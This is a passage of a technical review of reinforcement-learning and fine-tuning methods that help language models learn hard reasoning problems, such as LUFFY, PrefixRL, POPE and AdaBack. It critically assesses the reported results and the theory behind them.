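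Some of the improvement in every row must come from learning how to give an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the untrained model scored 11.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. It must often have failed to give an answer that the checker could read.

### How imitation goes wrong

SFT lowers −Σ log π(token | problem, earlier tokens), where the sum runs over the stored trace. The sum is lowest when the model gives that exact trace a probability of 1. A model can get there by learning the method or by linking the wording of the problem to the text that follows it, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. Learning the method is more efficient when there are tens of thousands of traces, but memorising the text becomes easy when the set is small and the model sees it several times.

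The same training makes the model's attempts less varied. Probabilities at each step add up to 1, so raising the probability of the stored solution's next token leaves less for the alternatives, including those that begin other correct solutions. If RL follows, attempts at the same problem tend to resemble one another and succeed or fail together, which leaves few differences in reward to learn from.

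Setlur and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned their Llama model on one of its own rare correct solutions to each hard problem before starting RL. Pass@1 rose, but the model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, soon collapsed. After about 100 steps of RL, pass@64 fell. They note that stopping SFT early may preserve some variety, but they think fixing the problem would take many more traces. Collecting those takes a lot of compute when the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts.

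Another option is to put stored traces directly into RL and correct for the fact that a different model wrote them. If μ is the model that wrote trace y, the standard correction multiplies the trace's contribution by an *importance weight*:

w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x) = Π π(token t | x, earlier tokens) / μ(token t | x, earlier tokens)

A trace's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences compound. If the model being trained gives each of 1,000 tokens 1 percent less probability than μ did, the weight is about 0.00004. If it gives each token 1 percent more, the weight is about 21,000. One trace can dominate an update while most others have almost no effect. Developers usually limit, or *clip*, extreme weights. This makes training more stable, but the gradient no longer points exactly towards a higher success rate. Weighting each token separately avoids the product,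 but it ignores how unlikely the model was to reach that point in the text. Setlur and colleagues found such training unstable on their stored traces, with signs of memorisation and a risk that the reward would collapse.

Training on text that the model wrote recently causes far fewer problems. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* reuses attempts from earlier in the same training run and reports results comparable to the best of 15 recent models, with 30 to 450 times fewer sampled attempts. However, its training method tended to shorten answers, and when the stored data was very far from what the current model would write, the model's habit of reviewing its own work collapsed.

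### Adding a stored trace to an RL group

LUFFY is meant to use a stronger model's solutions without these failures. For each problem, Yan and colleagues group seven traces from the model being trained with one from DeepSeek-R1, and calculate advantages over the whole group. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, DeepSeek-R1's trace is the only success and gets an advantage of 0.875. If six succeed, DeepSeek-R1's trace gets 0.125, and if all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The model therefore imitates DeepSeek-R1 less as its own attempts improve.

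The objective adds a term for the stored trace to the usual RL term:

(1/Z) × [ Σ over stored tokens of f(r) × A + Σ over the model's own tokens of the usual clipped term ]

Here A is the trace's advantage, Z is the total number of tokens, and r is the token's importance weight. Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1 for every token, as if it would always have written this trace. The weight r is then p, the probability that the model being trained gives the token. This means they don't need DeepSeek-R1's actual probabilities, and no weight can exceed 1. They don't clip the stored tokens.

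In the plain version, f(r) = r, and training reinforces a stored token in proportion to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to zero. The model therefore quickly learns the parts of DeepSeek-R1's solution it would nearly have written anyway, and learns little from the unfamiliar steps. In the experiments, this version improved fast at first, lost variety even faster than ordinary RL, and ended at about the same accuracy.

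*Policy shaping* replaces f(r) = r with f(r) = r / (r + 0.1), which gives unfamiliar tokens more weight. The table below, calculated from the formulas, shows the resulting push on a token for an advantage of 1, with SFT for comparison.

| Probability the model gives the token | SFT | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
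| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Shaping multiplies the push on rare tokens by up to ten and weakens it on tokens that are already likely. But a token the model would write once in 1,000 times still gets only about a hundredth of the push it would get from SFT. LUFFY is gentler than SFT largely because it starts slowly on the steps the model is least likely to write.

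On the six mathematics tests, LUFFY averaged 4.6 points more than ordinary RL. It also averaged 1.9 points more than SFT followed by RL, with 59 percent of the computing time. Outside mathematics, LUFFY was only half a point ahead of Yan and colleagues' own RL run on the same problems. The 6.2-point lead they report there is over the best RL model from other groups. LUFFY also beat ordinary RL on three other models, by 3.6 to 8.0 points.

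The most relevant result for this report comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordinary RL worked on an easy set of training problems. On a hard set, its reward fell to zero because the model hardly ever produced a correct attempt to learn from, while LUFFY's reward rose steadily. The model could evidently learn to solve such problems once it had DeepSeek-R1's traces to imitate. This doesn't show that the model already had the ability, since a stronger model wrote the solutions. The main test scores also don't show how much the range of problems the model can solve grew, because they measure only the average success of single attempts.

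### Training on what a scaffold produced

A scaffold can produce correct traces without a stronger model. If a model trained on these traces does as well without the scaffold, the scaffold's advantage has moved into the model's weights. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested whether this happens in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*.

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, on competition mathematics. The scaffold arranges many calls to the model in a tree. In each call at the bottom, the model attempts the problem independently. In each higher call, it reads several solutions from the level below and writes a new one, and the top call produces the final answer. A tree with three branches at each of two levels needs 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 calls, and the largest tree needed 85. The scaffold has no verifier or outside tools, so the solutions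 come entirely from the same model.

Gai and colleagues ran the scaffold on 1,500 problems, kept the runs whose final answer was right, and joined the attempts and final solution from each run into one continuous text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to write that text in a single response and tested it on 500 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 31 percent of them on its own and 43.6 percent with the 85-call scaffold. After training, its score without the scaffold levelled off near 36 percent.

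So without the scaffold, the trained model kept roughly 5 of the 12 or 13 points the scaffold had added. With 500 problems, sampling alone gives each score a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the share it kept is very uncertain. The trained model also writes several attempts before its final solution, and some of the gain may come from the extra text. It kept most of the benefit of small trees. As the trees grew, the scaffold kept improving but the trained model did not, and the model trained on three-level trees did very badly.

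Changing the amount of data or the length of training did not close the gap, and training more of the model's weights added at most a couple of points. A larger student, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, outperformed the scaffold. Gai and colleagues conclude that the small model lacks the capacity to carry out the scaffold's whole procedure in one pass. But the larger model probably solves more of these problems before any training, so its score alone doesn't show how much it learned from the scaffold.

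They found the same gap in tiny models that they trained from scratch on matching brackets and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A fine-tuned student did about as well as the model it started from, however many traces it was trained on. In several of these tests, the scaffold used a verifier while it worked and the student had none when tested, so the student lacked information as well as capacity. More room to write can partly replace a scaffold. In another test, on arithmetic, a model that wrote out 19 or all 20 steps of a calculation matched a scaffold that checked every step, while a model that wrote out only a few did much worse.

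The scaffolds that help most may also produce traces too long to train on. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for olympiad proofs, gained about 17 points on a test of such proofs from a scaffold that used 22 times as many tokens. A single run uses about 1.5 million tokens. Gai and colleagues tried small trees of five to seven calls on the same model and found no clear gain. Only a tree of 40 calls helped, and its traces ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window. *AgentArk* (2026) draws its training traces from a smaller scaffold, in which five copies of one model debate a problem for up to three rounds.

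A developer can shorten such traces by keeping the finished solution and leaving out the search. Ren and colleagues did this for theorems that a 7-billion-parameter prover could not prove in one piece. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model, planned each proof and broke it into smaller statements. The 7-billion-parameter prover then proved the statements one at a time, and software combined them into a full proof. This method proved a few hundred theorems. Ren and colleagues joined each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on the result, then trained it further with RL.

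Without the scaffold, that model proved 82.4 percent of a standard set of 244 test theorems within 32 attempts. The score also reflects expert iteration and RL, so it can't show how much the assembled proofs contributed. The assembled proofs do show that the small prover could prove every part of theorems it had failed to prove whole. It lacked a plan for those theorems, which a larger model supplied.

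### A few teacher solutions for the hardest problems

Cai and colleagues use far fewer outside solutions and choose the problems with care. Their training runs in three rounds, and each begins by sampling the current model up to 256 times on every training problem, with three different random seeds. The average position of the first correct attempt decides the problem's label:

| Label | First correct attempt |
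|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 8 |
| Hard | 9 to 32 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 |
| Beyond | none within 256 |

A teacher model then writes solutions for about ten Frontier problems and ten Beyond problems, chosen from those nearest the lower edge of each label. In practice the total ranged from 20 to 43 per round. The student trains on these solutions with SFT and then does ordinary RL on a chosen range of labels, such as Medium to Beyond. The range has to include enough problems that the model sometimes solves, or RL would have no correct answers to reward. Sampling then starts again with the improved model.

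Cai and colleagues applied this to five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of 500 easier competition problems. Average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models' and 10.3 points higher than after ordinary RL. The averages for each model, calculated from the paper's results, vary considerably.

| Model | Teacher solutions, all rounds | Base model, pass@256 | After ordinary RL | After the curriculum |
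|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 103 | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60 | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 70 | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

Each test counts equally in these averages, and the two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 1.1 points. Much of the lead over ordinary RL comes from the Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B, both of which ordinary RL made worse.

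The counts of individual problems are more persuasive. Across the five models, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved in 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 unsolved in total, so they failed on only 38 that the base models had solved. Chance can't explain such a lopsided result. However, the count for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looks wrong, because Cai and colleagues list 86 problems that the base model failed to solve, but its pass@256 scores imply only 53.

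The teacher's contribution is hard to determine. Cai and colleagues don't name the teacher, and they report no run with the same curriculum but without its solutions. Their method also differs from ordinary RL in its choice of problems and its repeated rounds. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL alone achieved 14 of the 17 points.

The training records give some indirect evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 113 Beyond problems among its 1,948 training problems. The teacher solved 15 of them in the first round, after which only 41 Beyond problems remained. At least 57 problems therefore became solvable although the student had never seen a solution to them, so it can't simply have memorised the teacher's answers. In the next two rounds the teacher wrote solutions to another 45 Beyond problems, yet the number remaining rose slightly, to 43 and then 45. If each solution had taught the student some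 mathematics it lacked, the later ones should have helped too. The pattern fits better with a single general change early in training.

That change may have been a better working habit. The teacher was instructed to justify every step in each trace, stop about halfway to check its work, try another approach and confirm at the end that its reasoning held together. A student could learn this routine from a few dozen examples and apply it to problems the teacher had not worked on. Yan and colleagues cite research by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) in which Llama 3.2 models soon stopped improving under RL because they lacked certain basic reasoning habits. The Llama model in Cai and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since RL alone made it worse but RL helped after the model had trained on a small number of teacher solutions.

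A more mundane explanation is that the student learned to finish its answers and put them in the expected format. The teacher's traces all ended with the answer in a box, which many automatic graders look for. Several of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3 percent of the 500 easier problems on the first attempt, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8 percent. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a leading reasoning model, solved only 15.2 percent. A short token limit or a mismatch in answer format could produce such scores. If so, the models could already solve some of the Beyond problems, but their answers were not marked correct.

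## Practising from partway through a correct solution

Training on a complete solution pushes the model to imitate text that it would almost never write. A gentler method gives the model only the opening of that solution, lets it finish the problem, and rewards it if the answer is right. The model then learns from text it wrote itself, and the opening only changes where it starts. Setlur and colleagues used a method of this kind, PrefixRL, on problems their Llama model had failed 512 times.

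### How PrefixRL works

The 1,000 problems came from the DAPO training set and the harder levels of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. Setlur and colleagues had one correct trace from the unchanged model for each problem. They cut each trace at three random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length and attached each opening to its problem, which gave 3,000 prefixed problems. They then ran RL on these and the 1,000 originals together, keeping the prefixes fixed.

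The model receives the opening of the solution as if it had just written it. In one example, the problem is to count the ways to colour a cube's corners black or white under a rule about neighbouring corners. The supplied text restates the rule several times, states that the two single-colour patterns obey it, and begins a check of a pattern with one black corner. The model has to continue from this rambling exploration, which is typical of reasoning models.

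For an attempt that starts after h supplied tokens, the update is

A × Σ over tokens after the first h of ∇ log π(token | problem, earlier tokens)

where A is the attempt's advantage within its group of eight. The supplied tokens influence what the model writes next, but they have no terms of their own in the sum. Developers call this *masking* the gradient. Training never raises the probability of the opening directly, so it needs no importance weights and doesn't teach the model to recite the stored text.

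Suppose a model finds the right approach to a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and finishes correctly half the time once it has. Starting from the problem alone, it succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, so all eight attempts in a group fail 99.6 percent of the time. If it starts from a partial solution that already contains the approach, all eight fail only 0.4 percent of the time, and nearly every group has both successes and failures to compare.

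Real problems seem to behave similarly. For five of them, Setlur and colleagues measured how often the base model finished correctly when given openings of different lengths. Accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key idea, such as a lemma due to Erdős, and then jumped. The model could evidently carry out the approach but almost never used it unaided. Five problems are only an illustration, though. A random cut will also sometimes fall before the key idea, which leaves the prefixed problem about as hard as the original.

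The solution can also be cut too late. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then use many tokens to check it, so the last fifth of a trace may contain only checks. If the model starts there, it could be rewarded for copying the answer from the opening. This would teach the model little about the original problems, so copying can't explain improvement on them.

Because the gradient is masked, the model doesn't learn directly from the prefixed problems how to begin a solution. It can learn some of this from the 1,000 original problems once it starts to solve a few of them. Setlur and colleagues also found that practice on prefixed problems improves performance on the originals even without training on the originals, which they call back-generalization.

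### Gains on training problems and new ones

Setlur and colleagues compared PrefixRL with ordinary RL and with three methods that train on the stored traces: SFT followed by RL, RL with importance weights, and LUFFY. They matched the methods by total compute, counting about 2N operations for each token that a model with N parameters samples and 6N for each token it trains on. For methods that used stored traces, they also counted the compute used to sample those traces.

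With equal computation, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was 45 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, SFT followed by RL, and more than three times as high. PrefixRL also needed about half the computation to reach the same accuracy. Ordinary RL improved slowly even when the number of attempts per problem rose from 8 to 64.

The compute saving remains after counting rejection sampling, but SFT followed by RL used the same traces and so needed the same initial sampling. Identifying the hard problems took at least another 512,000 attempts. The published accounting doesn't list these attempts, although every method would need them.

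A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 30 points over the best alternative in the same kind of comparison. That result is weaker evidence about problems a model fails unaided, because Setlur and colleagues chose the 1,000 problems based on what the Llama model failed, and some may have been much easier for Qwen.

After 200 steps, ordinary RL had improved performance on a small group of problems and left most of the others near where they began, whereas PrefixRL's gains were more evenly spread. PrefixRL also kept most of the model's original entropy, while SFT followed by RL reduced it to as little as 0.01. Each PrefixRL step also took less compute, because the model only has to write the rest of a prefixed solution, so a batch needed fewer than half as many sampled tokens as in ordinary RL.

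The Llama model improved on new problems too. Its pass@1 rose from 38.2 to 61.3 percent on AIME 2025, and from 29.2 to 49.4 percent on HMMT 2025, a harder student competition. It beat SFT followed by RL by a smaller margin, 12 points on AIME 2025, or between three and four problems.

On AIME 2025, PrefixRL's lead grew with the number of attempts, reaching 18 points at 8 attempts and 28 points at 64. Yue and colleagues had found that RL-trained models' lead over base models shrank with more attempts. However, PrefixRL's growing lead appears to be over other trained models, whose attempts may have become too similar. The curves also stop at 64 attempts.

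Setlur and colleagues then trained the Llama model on openings written by Qwen3-4B. These worked about as well as the Llama model's own, both on the training problems and on AIME 2025, and were easier to collect because Qwen solved the problems more often. If the Llama model had mainly been absorbing Qwen's knowledge, Qwen's openings should have worked better than its own. The result better fits the explanation that an opening only needs to bring the model to a point from which it can succeed.

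In the other direction, openings from the Llama model helped Qwen noticeably less, though the paper's main text calls this direction effective too. They were also harder to collect. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's traces are less likely to contain the intermediate steps that reveal a good strategy. So the source matters, at least when it is weaker than the model being trained.

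### How far out of reach the problems were

Setlur and colleagues say that PrefixRL expands the set of problems the model can solve. Their evidence is that pass@32 on the training problems kept rising under PrefixRL while it levelled off under the other methods, which means the model could solve more of these problems within 32 attempts. But in the strict sense the set could not grow, because the untrained Llama model had written all the stored solutions itself.

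The paper does not report how many attempts rejection sampling took, even as an average or a maximum. Setlur and colleagues must have counted them, because their version of RL with importance weights uses the number for each problem.

One clue comes from three hard problems in a separate experiment, for which an appendix lists the Llama model's pass@16 as 0.119, 0.074 and 0.063. The main text gives pass@32 as below 1 percent for all three, which is consistent only if the appendix figures are percentages. In that case the model would solve the problems about once in 13,000, 22,000 and 25,000 attempts, and 512 attempts at any one of them would find no correct solution at least 96 percent of the time. If the figures are proportions instead, the model would succeed about once in 130 to 250 attempts, and 512 straight failures would be unusual.

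The rates probably varied a lot across the 1,000 problems, and some easier ones may have been included because of bad luck or truncation. The stored traces could be up to 16,384 tokens long, but the paper doesn't state the limit for the 512 screening attempts.

It is also unclear where the rare successes came from. The Llama model might have solved few of these problems without its earlier training on OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning traces, however much Setlur and colleagues sampled it. They call the procedure self-improvement, which is accurate for the run itself, but the results don't show that the ability came from pretraining.

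Still, the model went from no successes in 512 samples to a success rate of more than 45 percent on single attempts. A developer who stopped after the 512 failures would have had no reason to expect such an improvement.

### Guidance from human solutions

PrefixRL needs at least one correct trace, which may take too much compute to find by sampling. In POPE, Qu and colleagues instead take the opening from a solution written by a person or another outside source. The two papers share some authors, including Setlur, a joint lead author on POPE, so they are not independent evidence.

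Before using outside solutions, they tried several ways of making ordinary RL explore more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed 128 times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. One approach added an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability more widely over possible next tokens. The model's outputs became increasingly random early in training and never recovered, and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt stayed close to that of ordinary RL.

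Qu and colleagues also raised the limit on how far one update can increase a token's probability, so that training would reinforce rare correct steps more strongly. This had much the same result. They explain that a single large update takes probability away from the tokens the model used to favour without properly teaching it the rare solution. The model becomes less certain everywhere, and the effect builds up over training.

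Another approach rewards the model for pass@k, to encourage variety within a group of attempts. Larger values of k made both pass@1 and pass@k worse. If the model never solves a problem, pass@k is zero for every k, so this objective provides no training signal either. When a group contains a success, the objective gives some of the credit to the wrong attempts, which weakens the contrast between right and wrong attempts that RL depends on.

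Adding easier problems to the training set can limit how much a model improves on hard ones, even though the easier problems might be expected to teach it useful skills. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30 percent of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below what it achieved when trained on them alone. Mixing in problems that it solved about 60 percent of the time was worse still. The researchers attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of RL to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of progress on others.

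The effect also appeared with just two problems. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated easy problem of similar difficulty slowed it badly. So transfer from easier problems is possible, but it depends on a similarity that a large mixed training set can't guarantee.

POPE adds guided versions of the hard problems, which include the opening of a solution. For each problem, Qu and colleagues test openings of several lengths and choose the shortest from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt shows the opening as a partial response and instructs the model to study it and continue, whereas PrefixRL presents the opening as the model's own reasoning. Training uses equal numbers of guided and original problems.

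All the results below are without guidance. The first two columns of numbers are for the hard training problems, and the last two are for new competition problems.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| The same with guided versions (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
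| RL on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same with guided versions (POPE) | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| SFT on openings completed by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

Ordinary RL alone raised pass@1 on the hard problems by 13 points, and guidance added only two more. Guidance helped more at pass@16, where it added almost 10 points, and when the training set also contained many easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems, the model barely learned to solve the hard ones reliably under ordinary RL, and guidance restored most of the lost improvement.

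On AIME 2025, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came from the easy problems. Training with 1,000 of them raised pass@1 from 48.1 to 61.9 percent, and guidance added another 0.1 points. On HMMT 2025, guidance added 3.4 points at pass@1 and 10 points at pass@16. Both tests are small, so a 3-point difference is about one problem.

SFT on the full human solutions made the model worse on both competitions, which suggests that the human text was a poor target for imitation. SFT on the same openings as POPE, followed by the model's own correct completions, did less damage but still fell well short of ordinary RL on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on human solutions, so the table has no result for it.

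Qu and colleagues kept only problems with no success in 128 attempts. As the first row shows, however, the untrained model succeeded in 0.6 percent of fresh attempts and solved 7.4 percent of the problems within 16 attempts. If the model's true success rate on a problem were 0.57 percent, the unrounded average, it would fail 128 times in a row almost half the time. The model therefore probably solves many of these problems about once in a few hundred attempts, which helps explain why ordinary RL could make progress on them.

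### How much help to give, and who supplies it

Other researchers have tested the same idea with different sources and amounts of help. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the final solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, without the long exploratory reasoning that preceded them. During training, the prompt contained the first half of the solution, and later only the first quarter. The dataset consists of DeepSeek-R1's output, although Setlur and colleagues describe the hints as derived from human solutions.

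Li and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting a solution into two parts. If the model would write the first part with probability 1/1,000 and could then complete the second with probability 1/1,000, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If it is given the first part, it succeeds about once in a thousand. In general, a hint that splits the difficulty evenly reduces the number of attempts needed to about its square root. Li and colleagues assume in their formal argument that the model had a reasonable chance of writing the hint itself, which is uncertain when the hint comes from a much larger model.

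A 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained this way improved from 61.8 to 72.5 percent on AIME 2024 and from 49.5 to 62.3 percent on AIME 2025. These gains are measured from the starting model, so they include any improvement that ordinary RL would have produced. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues found that RL on easy problems lowered pass@k at large k, while RL on hard problems raised it but took much longer. Adding hints sped up learning and kept pass@k above that of RL on easy problems at every k tested. They counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most once in eight attempts, a much weaker criterion than 512 failures.

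The right amount of help changes as the model learns. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) adjust it separately for each problem with AdaBack, a noisy search for the least help that still produces some success. Suppose the model has just practised with 60 percent of a reference solution. If its average reward was below a set threshold, next time it gets a random share between 60 percent and the current upper limit, which starts at 100 percent. Otherwise, it gets a random share between 0 and 60 percent.

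They use an artificial task to show why starting partway through a solution helps. The model receives 16 binary digits and must write 16 pairs of digits. It may choose the first digit of each pair freely, but the second must be 1 if an odd number of these three digits are 1, and 0 otherwise: the corresponding input digit, the digit just chosen, and the second digit of the previous pair. A model that guesses gets all 16 pairs right once in 65,536 attempts on average. If it is given all but the last pair, it guesses right half the time. It can learn that step first, then practise from progressively earlier points in the sequence.

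Amani and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 1,024 correct examples. After SFT followed by ordinary RL, the model's reward stayed at 0.1, which it received just for writing the right number of digits. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 steps. An earlier method, which had the model practise from every point in the solution without adapting to its progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 steps.

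This is better evidence of a new ability than the mathematics results. The model seems to have started at chance, so training had to teach it the rule, not just make a rare success common. However, the correct sequences came from outside the model, and the rule is far simpler than anything in a competition problem.

AdaBack also outperformed ordinary RL on mathematics datasets such as GSM8K, including a version with all the numbers written in base 7. But it did not help instruction-tuned models, or cases where pretraining had already covered most of the problem types. PrefixRL and POPE did help instruction-tuned models, most likely because they were applied to much harder problems. Qu and colleagues note that the earlier work mostly used short answers and problems that were not very hard. They also found that one fixed opening per problem was enough for a model that reasons at length, because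 it often goes back over the supplied steps.

A model can also be given a subgoal, plan or abstraction instead of the opening of a solution. This gives it an idea to work with but leaves it to write the steps. Qu and colleagues cite Chen, Peng and colleagues' *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), which introduced NuRL, among works that extract such guidance from human or other outside data. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints. When every attempt in a group fails, the second model receives one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and proposes hints aimed at the error. Training favours hints that lead to some successes and whose benefit should carry over to attempts without a hint.

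Where the model gets help may matter as much as how much it gets. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) argues that the first half of a solution often consists of routine steps the model could write itself. Its method supplies only the steps where the model gets stuck and gradually withdraws them. The trained models had higher pass@k than both their base models and models trained by ordinary RL at every k tested, although the lead narrowed as k grew. These results compare trained and base models more directly than those for PrefixRL. The narrowing is what one would expect if the base model could reach many of the same solutions with enough attempts.

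Two methods closely resemble PrefixRL, but neither repeats its main experiment. *PROS* reuses promising openings from the model's own earlier attempts, favouring those with the most uncertain outcomes. It reports higher accuracy than strong alternatives and more efficient training. Its main purpose is to avoid resampling the same early steps, so it doesn't test whether problems with hundreds of failures become solvable. *Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts the length of the openings so that a chosen share of attempts succeed, then shortens them to nothing by the end of training. On hard mathematics, the unaided test performance of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way kept improving after ordinary GRPO had levelled off.

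Baidu also used this idea to train its large model ERNIE 5.0. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), groups in which every attempt failed were slowing RL down, so Baidu added partial sketches of the reasoning to hard problems. The amount of help depended on how well the model had done on each problem before RL, and it decreased over time.

### Code and tasks with many actions

Outside mathematics, a solution often opens with a series of actions and not just text. A coding agent, a model that edits and runs programs over many steps, can't continue from the middle of a task unless the files are in the right state. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) therefore reruns the saved actions to rebuild the files, the tool outputs and the conversation. The model then takes over, and training masks the replayed actions as PrefixRL masks its prefixes.

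Work on code has also changed the form of the help. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V3 a coding agent's failed run and the correct fix, asks it to explain what went wrong, and adds the explanation to the problem statement as a hint. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens in any order, so training can reveal scattered parts of a correct program as well as its beginning. Both methods use the correct program, so later success can't be attributed to the model alone.

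*From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) tests a model on household tasks in which it must find, clean, heat or move objects through a series of actions. Before training, the model succeeded in 23.6 percent of attempts and solved 53 percent of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO, without a teacher, raised these figures to 63.6 and 87.3 percent. When the researchers added openings from a teacher's successful runs, training on the teacher's actions worked consistently better than masking them, which means replaying them only as context.

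That is the opposite of what we would expect from PrefixRL's results, but a difference between the tasks may explain it. An action such as opening a drawer is short, and the model is probably already fairly likely to produce it. Learning to copy it should therefore disturb the model much less than learning to copy thousands of tokens of unlikely mathematical reasoning. Masking may matter most when the stored text is long and unlike what the model would write.

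Testers can use the same starting points without training the model. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) replays a recorded coding run up to the step that decided its outcome, then gives the model at most three steps to finish the task. This can reveal some ability in a model that would fail if it started from the beginning. The score depends on the test's settings. With a limit of 512 tokens per step, 95 percent of the model's outputs broke off in the middle of a command, and doubling the limit raised the share of usable commands from 68 to 80 percent.

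## What theory says about reach, elicitation and new ability

Suppose a learner must write 20 binary digits, and only one of the 2^20 possible sequences earns a reward. Even a sequence with 19 correct digits scores zero. A learner that guesses at random needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to get its first reward, and each failure rules out only one sequence.

If the learner has the correct sequence, it can learn the last digit first and work back to the beginning, as in Amani and colleagues' digit task. At about two attempts per digit, it learns the whole sequence in about 40 attempts.

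Setlur and colleagues use this example to show how far PrefixRL, which has a model finish partly written solutions, can outperform ordinary RL. They prove that a learner without the sequence can't do well unless it makes an enormous number of attempts. Averaged over all possible sequences of H digits, its success rate after M attempts is at most

M / 2^H + 1 / (2^H − M)

For 20 digits and 1,000 attempts, this is about 0.1 percent. The number of attempts that PrefixRL needs doesn't grow exponentially with H.

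This example is a worst case, and it leaves out the work of obtaining the sequence. In the proof, the sequence comes from a policy that already produces the correct answer. A learner that had to find it by rejection sampling would need about a million attempts, as many as ordinary RL. Language models also don't guess at random. The Llama model in the PrefixRL experiments eventually solved all 1,000 of its hard problems, which would have been impossible if it had picked every token at random. So the example explains why part of a solution can help so much, but it doesn't predict how many attempts would be avoided on real problems.

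### What the PrefixRL theorems assume

PrefixRL trains partly on altered problems, so the best model for its training objective might not be the best at the original problems. Setlur and colleagues prove that the two goals agree under certain assumptions. Write J(π) for model π's average success on the original problems, and J_pre(π) for the PrefixRL objective, which adds its success on the prefixed ones. Then

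if π maximises J_pre, it also maximises J

The proof relies on a model μ that reproduces every stored solution with certainty. This model solves all the original problems and completes all the prefixes, so it gets the highest possible score on both. Any other model with the same total score must also get the highest possible score on the original problems.

A further theorem limits how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. It covers a version of PrefixRL that estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to success, then shifts probability towards the better tokens. After T updates with N attempts each, the shortfall is, up to a constant factor, at most

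√( KL(μ‖π₀) / T ) + √( log(T|F| / δ) / N )

Here π₀ is the base model, and KL(μ‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far μ's solutions are from the base model's usual output. |F| is the number of functions the method can choose from for its estimates, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The left-hand term grows with the divergence, so a base model further from the stored solutions needs more updates. The right-hand term is the error from making estimates with a limited number of attempts. Halving the left-hand term takes roughly four times as many updates, and halving the right-hand term takes roughly four times as many attempts.

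Both theorems assume that the stored solutions are correct and that some setting of the network's weights would reproduce them all. "Correct" means only that the verifier accepted the solution, so the theorems guarantee a high reward but not sound reasoning.

A large network could probably satisfy the assumption by memorising 1,000 stored solutions, although a model that only reproduced them would be useless on anything else. J covers only the training problems, so the theorems guarantee nothing about new ones. The assumption may fail for solutions from an elaborate scaffold, because the network may be unable to represent them. This may have happened with the small Qwen model that Gai and colleagues trained on scaffold traces.

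The algorithm in the proof also uses the stored solutions more fully than PrefixRL does in practice. It can start from any point in a solution. Half the time it takes the solution's own next token before the model continues, so it learns directly that this token leads to success. PrefixRL did neither in the main experiments, where all the openings ended 40 to 80 percent of the way through a solution.

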